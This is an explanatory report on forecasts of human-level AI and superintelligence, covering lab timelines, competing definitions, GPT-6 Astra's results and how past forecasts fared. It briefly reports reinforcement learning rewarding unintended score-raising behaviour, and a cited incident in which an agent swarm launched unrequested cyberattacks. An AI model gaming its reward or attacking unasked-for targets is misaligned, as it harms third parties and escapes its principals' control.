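# Is human-level AI a realistic near-term target, and what would lie between it and superintelligence?

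## What the laboratories say they will build, and why the claim is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, writing software or doing research at a desk. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. Companies and researchers define both terms differently, which matters when someone claims to have built such a system. For most of the history of computing, both ideas were speculative. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, now calls human-level AGI "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and Meta (the owner of Facebook)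 have been especially explicit about this target.

### The stated aims and dates

OpenAI has given the most specific dates. In the autumn of 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals, an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said the company might completely fail to meet them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first goal met. By "intern" the company means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the wider programme that June in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), which lists an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

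OpenAI has given differing accounts of what it expects by March 2028. In 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, Pachocki described a system that delivers complex research projects autonomously from end to end. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki were writing that AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with its staff by March 2028. In September the company spoke of an automated researcher working under human supervision. These claims differ enough in strength that OpenAI could achieve the weakest by the deadline without achieving the strongest.

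Google DeepMind's leaders point to roughly 2030 for AGI. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, reported that date from the laboratory's own safety paper. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and then chief executive, still expected AGI by 2030 (Fast Company Middle East, *Demis Hassabis isn't shying away from AI's biggest questions*, 2026). Three months later Alphabet, Google's parent company, made Hassabis its chief scientist and chair of the laboratory and put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) quotes no new date, but reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought the change would accelerate AGI. In an interview on 29 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists to design, train and debug their successors,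 a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" and sets the bar above the abilities of a typical person. In January 2026 he wrote that such AI could be two years away and that systems would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", as Semafor reported. In his latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) writes that AI is already passing human abilities "in domain after domain" and asks for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a halt because, he argues, authoritarian states must not get there first and the benefits are large.

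Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, speaks of superintelligence rather than human-level AI. "Developing superintelligence is now in sight," he wrote in a 2025 letter that VentureBeat reprinted. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he promised that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years", mainly for invention. He describes it as "beyond human capacity", but this gives no usable test, because a pocket calculator is beyond human capacity at arithmetic.

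The dates cluster between 2028 and the early 2030s, but they agree less than this suggests because they refer to different systems: an automated researcher, a system better than humans at nearly everything, and a superintelligence that everyone can use.

### How developers make and run present systems

Nearly all the systems in question begin with *pretraining*. Developers gather an enormous quantity of text and computer code and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then feed the tokens to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the training program computes a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it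 one in a hundred. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats this across the whole collection. Grammar, facts about the world and the habits of argument found in textbooks all help with the prediction, so the network learns them. The resulting network is good at continuing text but rather poor at doing what a user asks.

*Reinforcement learning* supplies much of the rest. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from automatically checking whether the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. Elsewhere, developers use human ratings or another model's judgement. The method's weakness, like that of any incentive scheme, is that it strengthens any behaviour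 that raises the score, including behaviour the developers did not intend.

A trained model can also give better answers if it uses more computation on each one. It can write out intermediate steps, check them and try another approach when one fails, or it can produce many candidate answers from which another process picks one. Researchers call this extra computation *test-time compute*. Storyboard18 reports that Pachocki named test-time compute and better algorithms as OpenAI's two main strategies for reaching superintelligence.

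An *agent* is a model running in a loop with tools. It reads a goal, issues a command such as "search these files" or "run this test", receives the result, and chooses its next command, continuing for minutes or days. One agent can start others and divide the work among them. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time, not how much the agents achieved. Teams of agents also fail in new ways. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

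All of this takes *compute*, the calculation used to train or run AI systems. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by this rule its pretraining took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, gives the same figure for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, nearly seventy times as much.

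Counting raw operations understates progress, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer of them. *Effective compute* corrects for this by counting an algorithm that is twice as efficient as twice the compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Each year, hardware has delivered about 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times, and training algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year, warning that each factor is uncertain and the product more so. Effective compute measures input, so the pace of progress also depends on how ability responds to it. If each further gain in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year produces only steady progress, whereas if ability rises in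 proportion to effective compute, progress is explosive. Genewein and colleagues think it is impossible at present to say definitively how ability will respond.

*AI R&D* is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, done by people and increasingly by AI systems. The research group Epoch AI divides it into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments and training, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into the same phases. Between January and August 2026 it recorded an increase in agent activity in every phase, though high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

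### The machine that designs better machines

The idea that AI might take over AI R&D is older than any of these companies. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

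The argument establishes that machines could keep improving without human designers, but not how quickly. A machine might design a slightly better successor, which would find the next improvement harder to make, and so on until progress stopped.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, considered how fast research might progress if machines did it. He assumed that a fixed yearly budget buys more machines as computing gets cheaper, and that computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Each doubling of the research workforce then takes less time than the one before. If the first takes four years and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor, the doublings take 4, 2, 1, ½ years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight years. In this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity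 grows, whereas in exponential growth it stays the same. No physical process reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect that frictions in any finite system would bend the curve into an S shape well before then, though nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

The laboratories' claims therefore raise two questions. Is human-level AI by the mid-2030s credible? And if somebody builds it, would superintelligence follow within months, over decades, or not at all?

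The answers depend on each other because a human-level system could do AI research. A company with an AGI could run many copies of it to develop its successor. Even before AGI, AI that can do only part of a researcher's job may speed up the research that leads to it, so a forecast that extends the past rate of progress could predict AGI too late. OpenAI's plan relies on AI speeding up research. Its automated researcher need not match a typical person at teaching a class or running a shop, and Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to become "the determining factor of the pace of progress" within a few years. Some of this research work is already automated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models could barely write one sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies.

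Writing code is only one part of AI research, however. OpenAI itself expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks and the supply of compute to limit progress. If those limits take effect early, human-level AI and superintelligence would both arrive later. Some sceptics hold that even AGI would change less than its builders suppose. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI as "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open possibility, in which AGI has effects as profound as those of the internet or the smartphone, but slowly enough for societies to adapt.

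### What the companies stand to gain, and what they can see

The people who announce these dates need to raise sums that only very large expectations can justify. eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan* put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at $1.4 trillion, a figure Altman gave on the same occasion as the 2028 goal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*, reported a five-year prediction from Zuckerberg when Meta's free cash flow had fallen by 91% and its shares by 10%. The blogger Jeremy Daly, recalling Meta's earlier bet on the virtual worlds of the "metaverse", argues that Zuckerberg persuades shareholders to be patient by presenting a technically possible future as imminent, then changes the target when adoption disappoints.

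Rivalry also encourages laboratories to sound confident, because one that sounds less confident than its competitors may lose investors and staff to them. Altman and Pachocki concede that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". Warnings of danger can also serve a laboratory's interests, because they make its product sound powerful and can lead to regulation, whose costs established firms can bear more easily than newcomers. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which firms get rules shaped to suit them.

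A subtler problem with OpenAI's "intern" is that the company chose the goal, wrote the definition, collected the data and announced the result. The definition includes tasks of a few days, but by OpenAI's own figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The phrase "under human direction" allows for such interventions, but an outside examiner might have set a different standard.

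The statements still have some value as evidence, because the laboratories use models before anyone else can, watch their own experiments succeed or fail, and know how their researchers spend the day. The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computation a day by August 2026, up from modest amounts in January. The figure is based on OpenAI's list prices, so it overstates the expense if the company's costs are lower. But the rise suggests that researchers find the agents useful, since staff with deadlines do not usually keep using a tool that wastes their time. Only an insider could have supplied the figure, and OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to track such progress publicly.

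A company's sacrifices deserve more weight than its predictions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A firm that only wanted to look formidable had easier ways to do so. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the speed of progress, though sincere people with good data still misjudge how long a trend will last. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that the present pace may hold until at least 2030, but that current methods may equally reach their natural limits by then.

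## Choosing a definition of human-level AI and of superintelligence that can be checked

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had launched three days earlier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Neither man offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society (2026) noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was expecting AGI by 2030. Much of this disagreement over timing comes from the different thresholds the speakers have in mind.

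To check a claim that an AI system is human-level or superintelligent, an examiner needs to know which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, how much help it may have, and how many tasks it may fail. Most definitions in use leave at least one of these unspecified.

### Work and money

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote it as an example of definitions that mainly suit the organisations trying to build AGI. It is also hard to apply, because "most" could refer to wages, hours or the number of distinct tasks, and it is unclear whether nursing and bricklaying count. In addition, once a machine does a task cheaply, people pay less for it, and the valuable work left over is whatever the machine cannot do. A fair test would have to fix the list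 of jobs and their value at a date before the machine arrived.

Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the usual definition, AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. This definition requires AI only to match people, not outperform them, and counts professions rather than money. Other forecasters ignore abilities and look for a large effect on the economy, which statisticians can measure only after it has happened.

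The easiest definition to check is also the least informative. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) repeats a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could verify the profit, but as the paper points out, the iPhone has also made billions and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

### Percentiles of human performance

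In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on two scales, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises as depth (how well a system performs) and breadth (whether it is narrow or general). On the depth scale, an "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. General systems must also be able to learn new skills, but they don't need a body.

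Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI", which they describe as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. But "Competent AGI" is defined by the median adult who has the relevant skill, which can be a much higher bar than the median of all adults. The median adult cannot translate Korean into Finnish at all, while the median adult with that skill is a working translator. A system could therefore pass the median of all adults on thousands of tasks years before it passed the median of the people who do those tasks for a living.

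Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the breadth scale for having only two values and propose five levels of generality, the highest of which covers the entire range of human cognitive tasks. Neither scheme includes the tests an examiner would need. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris, write that there is still "no clear framework" for measuring progress toward AGI and propose one organised around human cognitive abilities. Google launched a public competition to build the evaluations, according to *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

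### A score adapted from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues went further and proposed a numerical score. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies underlying abilities by grouping tests that the same people tend to do well on. Their test covers ten of these abilities, each worth ten points, and specifies tasks for each, many adapted from psychological tests for people. A system that scores all 100 points is an AGI.

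| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage are striking because the tasks are ordinary, such as remembering the gist of a story or continuing to apply a correction that a user made earlier. Developers compensate by giving the model a very long text containing everything it might need, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

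The total has drawn more criticism than the profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the ten scores lets a high score in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system with no memory between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, however fast it is. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% and still have no lasting memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Switching to a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) does not solve the problem either, because it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and show none of the progress between them.

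The pass mark is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks represent mastery of every tested area, and many graduates would presumably fall short. Still, this is the easiest of the cognitive definitions to check, because it specifies its reference group and tasks, and an outsider can repeat the grading. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted.

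### Uneven ability

Researchers call an uneven profile like GPT-5's "jagged". Hendrycks and colleagues find that models are strongest where training data are abundant, as in general knowledge, writing and mathematics. Automatic marking of answers during reinforcement learning probably helps too. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for systems from several model families and found largely the same order of strengths in all of them. Language, factual memory and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions and object permanence were among the weakest. Object permanence is the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, which human infants acquire before they can talk.

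Meanwhile, AI's strongest abilities have surpassed those of experts. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best known bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. OpenAI also reports in the announcement that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

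Because AI's abilities are uneven, there will probably be no moment when it is simply "as good as a person". By the time a system reaches the median person on its weakest tasks, it will have been superhuman at others for years, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start. This unevenness is also why small differences in a definition's wording matter so much. A developer can meet a threshold of "most" tasks while leaving out the system's weakest abilities, whereas the date of meeting "virtually all" depends on them.

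### What an employer would choose

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what an AI company would prefer, which avoids long lists of tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), is reached when the company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

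Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is broader than SAR. Kokotajlo and colleagues require it to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and they label it "AGI" in their charts. Their "AGI" is therefore far more capable than the median person Genewein and colleagues have in mind. Their forecasts for SAR and TED-AI also differ. In November 2026 they thought SAR was likely to arrive during 2027 but gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

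A company choosing between employees and machines would consider cost, reliability and the trouble of supervision, which benchmarks tend to miss. But no company faces that choice, because real laboratories have both. A laboratory may well keep its researchers after SAR arrives because they and the AI do better together than either does alone. Outsiders therefore can't rely on mass redundancies as the signal. They have to use how much work the AI does unaided to estimate which a company would choose, and the companies hold most of that information.

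SAR is the milestone most directly relevant to what follows human-level AI, even though a system could reach it and still be very bad at giving legal advice or following a film.

### A measure with no threshold

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does not mention people. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

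The agent, π, is any rule that picks the next action from what has been observed so far. The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and Σ sums over every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in that program.

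Suppose only two environments existed, with shortest programs of 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complicated one would score 0.8/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.1001. Playing the complicated one perfectly would add less than 0.001. Each complicated environment counts for little, although there are far more complicated environments than simple ones.

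Υ varies continuously because expected reward can take any value on its scale, so an agent that does slightly better in one environment scores slightly higher. The human level stands out on this scale only because people happen to be there. This is why Genewein and colleagues accept rough boundaries for AGI and ASI.

Nobody can compute the score, however. Finding K(μ) would require trying every shorter program, some of which run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which ones will. The sum also has infinitely many terms. No agent has a higher Υ than Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, though a specialist may beat it in a particular environment. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, starts with the same preference for short programs, revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected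 future reward. AIXI is also incomputable, so real systems can only approach its score from below, and the simplest methods of doing so need enormous increases in compute for small gains.

Critics also question whether average performance across all computable worlds has much to do with usefulness in this one. The measure cannot be used to certify a system as an AGI, but it gives a precise sense in which intelligence could extend well past the human level, and an upper limit that applies even to a superintelligence.

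### Where superintelligence begins

Morris and colleagues reserve their highest level for a system that outperforms every individual. But a machine better than every living physicist might still do worse than the thousands of physicists and engineers who together design a particle accelerator. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare ASI with organisations. They define it as a system that, across virtually all domains, reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. For a group of 30,000 experts, that means 300,000 expert-years of work in one year.

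The experts in this comparison have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without this limit, the bar would rise whenever people got better tools, and a large enough group could meet any challenge by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once a large group of people working with it does no better than the system alone. They set it aside partly because people can use AI to extend their abilities, which might raise the bar much higher.

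No one can assemble 30,000 experts and take away their modern computers, but problems that whole research fields failed to solve in the decades before 2010 provide a rough substitute for that test. OpenAI has used AI to prove that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. A series of such results would show that a system exceeds what a field can do in mathematics. The system would still not be an ASI, just as AlphaGo was not one after its victories at the board game Go, because Genewein and colleagues require superhuman ability in almost every domain. TED-AI, which is measured against individual experts, lies between their AGI and their ASI.

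### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

In February 2026, four philosophers and computer scientists argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) that it does. They count a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and they look for increasingly demanding evidence of this. As Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes it, the first tier of evidence requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the second requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They held that leading models had already passed both tiers. Astra, which scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, is stronger than those models, so it meets this definition.

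Astra fails the SAR test. OpenAI said in the month of the launch that its agents still worked under human direction and often needed people to step in. A company in that position would not replace the world's best researchers with its agents. Two months later, Lifland and colleagues, who expect SAR sooner than almost anyone else, still considered it a future development.

Nobody can yet say whether Astra meets the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. Their published scores stop at GPT-5, and the AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The main obstacle is again memory. OpenAI has given Astra an experimental feature that keeps notes during long coding sessions and lets the model search its earlier work. An examiner could award points for this as long-term storage or reject it as another contortion.

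A similar choice has already changed a headline result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, which makes this a rare proper comparison with ordinary people. The organisation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says it is "not claiming" that Astra has this ability, because the games are closed-ended, unlike the real world.

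It is also unclear whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Bauschard (2026) observed in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence did not show that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, and that OpenAI had not officially declared that it had built AGI.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues argue that machines' intelligence should be judged by the same standard as people's. People infer one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and on much weaker evidence than language models have provided. Chen and colleagues therefore see a double standard when critics demand perfection, a body or independent goals from a machine. Extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* give their replies to particular objections. To the objection that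 models invent facts, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that models seldom act unless asked, they reply that the same was true of the Oracle of Delphi. To the objection that models learn from far more data than a child does, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this confuses high scores with general intelligence, which historically meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations. They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Trained pigeons can tell whether photographs they have never seen contain people, yet few would credit them with abstract thought. In one experiment they cite, language models often agreed with human judges about the reliability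 of news sources, but when the evidence was mixed, the humans tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently.

Some philosophers, such as Tim Maudlin, take the point about processes further. Commenting on the Daily Nous article, he argues that a large enough look-up table could reply correctly to every typed question without being intelligent at all. This is a serious objection to inferring minds from behaviour, but it matters little for forecasts, because a table that could do all of a laboratory's research would change the world as much as a thinker that could.

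Daniel Story found a weakness in the definition Chen and colleagues use. They begin with the tasks humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve moving about, Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand as biased toward humans. A system will always eventually meet a definition that drops the tasks it fails.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument about mathematics is weaker. They play down AI's proofs as quick recombinations of known techniques, applied to problems that in some cases had stayed open because few people had tried them. That explanation does not fit the gaps between primes, which number theorists have studied intensively. ARC-AGI-3 is also evidence against the claim that models cope badly with anything new, at least in small, rule-bound worlds. Their better evidence is that models still need people to set tasks, check results and correct long pieces of work.

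That dependence separates the definition Astra meets from the one it fails. Anyone who accepts Chen and colleagues' standard can date AGI to February 2026 or earlier, but that date is little help in predicting when AI research will run without human researchers. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that sceptics keep moving the threshold toward superintelligence, and some do. But forecasters have a good reason to use the higher thresholds, because the largest predicted consequences, including rapid progress toward ASI, depend on AI that can do the whole job.

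## Checking how earlier forecasts turned out

Anyone can score a forecast that names a date, a measurable outcome, and a range or probability showing the forecaster's confidence. Two predictions made on a podcast nearly meet this standard. The statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need ten to fifteen years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one to two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* gives relevant results from ForecastBench, which compares language models' predictions of real events with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had probably caught up by July 2026. That fits Cowen's range but not Silver's,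 unless Silver meant something broader than ForecastBench measures.

A common penalty for a probability forecast is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use the same penalty in pretraining. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so their penalties are about 2.5 and 3.8. A forecast of 50% would have received 0.7. One bad score proves little, since events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times. Judging forecasters fairly requires many questions, and a check that outcomes fall inside their stated ranges about as often as they should.

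### Promises from 1958 to 1988

AI's founders made forecasts that failed badly. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. A magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would be humanlike by about 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists all of these along with Good's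 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

These failures show that eminent people can be wrong by decades about their own field, and that enthusiasm for a new method is a poor guide to how far it will go. They also show that a machine can reach a milestone without having the ability the milestone was supposed to test. Simon and Newell thought of chess as a test of general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

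The earlier failures are weaker evidence that present forecasts are wrong. The archive collects predictions that failed or are still open, so nobody can use it to calculate how often AI predictions fail. Simon also had no series of measurements tracking progress toward his target. In 1968, the deadline for the chess prediction, the strongest programs still played well below master level. Today's forecasters have years of data on dozens of tests, many of which AI has already passed. And if Simon's twenty-year forecast were to overrun by the same factor as the ten-year chess forecast, it would come true in 2043, earlier than the dates many experts give now.

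### Benjamin Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Forecasts over the past two years mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared eighteen months of progress with his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI researchers, the public and company leaders. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That August he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public.

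| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
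| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The 80% time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges. Only his revenue forecast, $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

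Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI researchers did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been a pretty good forecast.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores climb. On a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who treats the first step as a gain of two points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%, and will miss most of the increase.

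### Superforecasters and researchers compared with the outcomes

The 2022 tournament supports Todd's ranking. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known by 2025. On four AI benchmarks, including the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. General caution about technology does not explain these low probabilities, because the same people greatly overestimated green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Those machines were removing 0.01 million tonnes a year by 2024, compared with the superforecasters' median forecast of 0.32 million.

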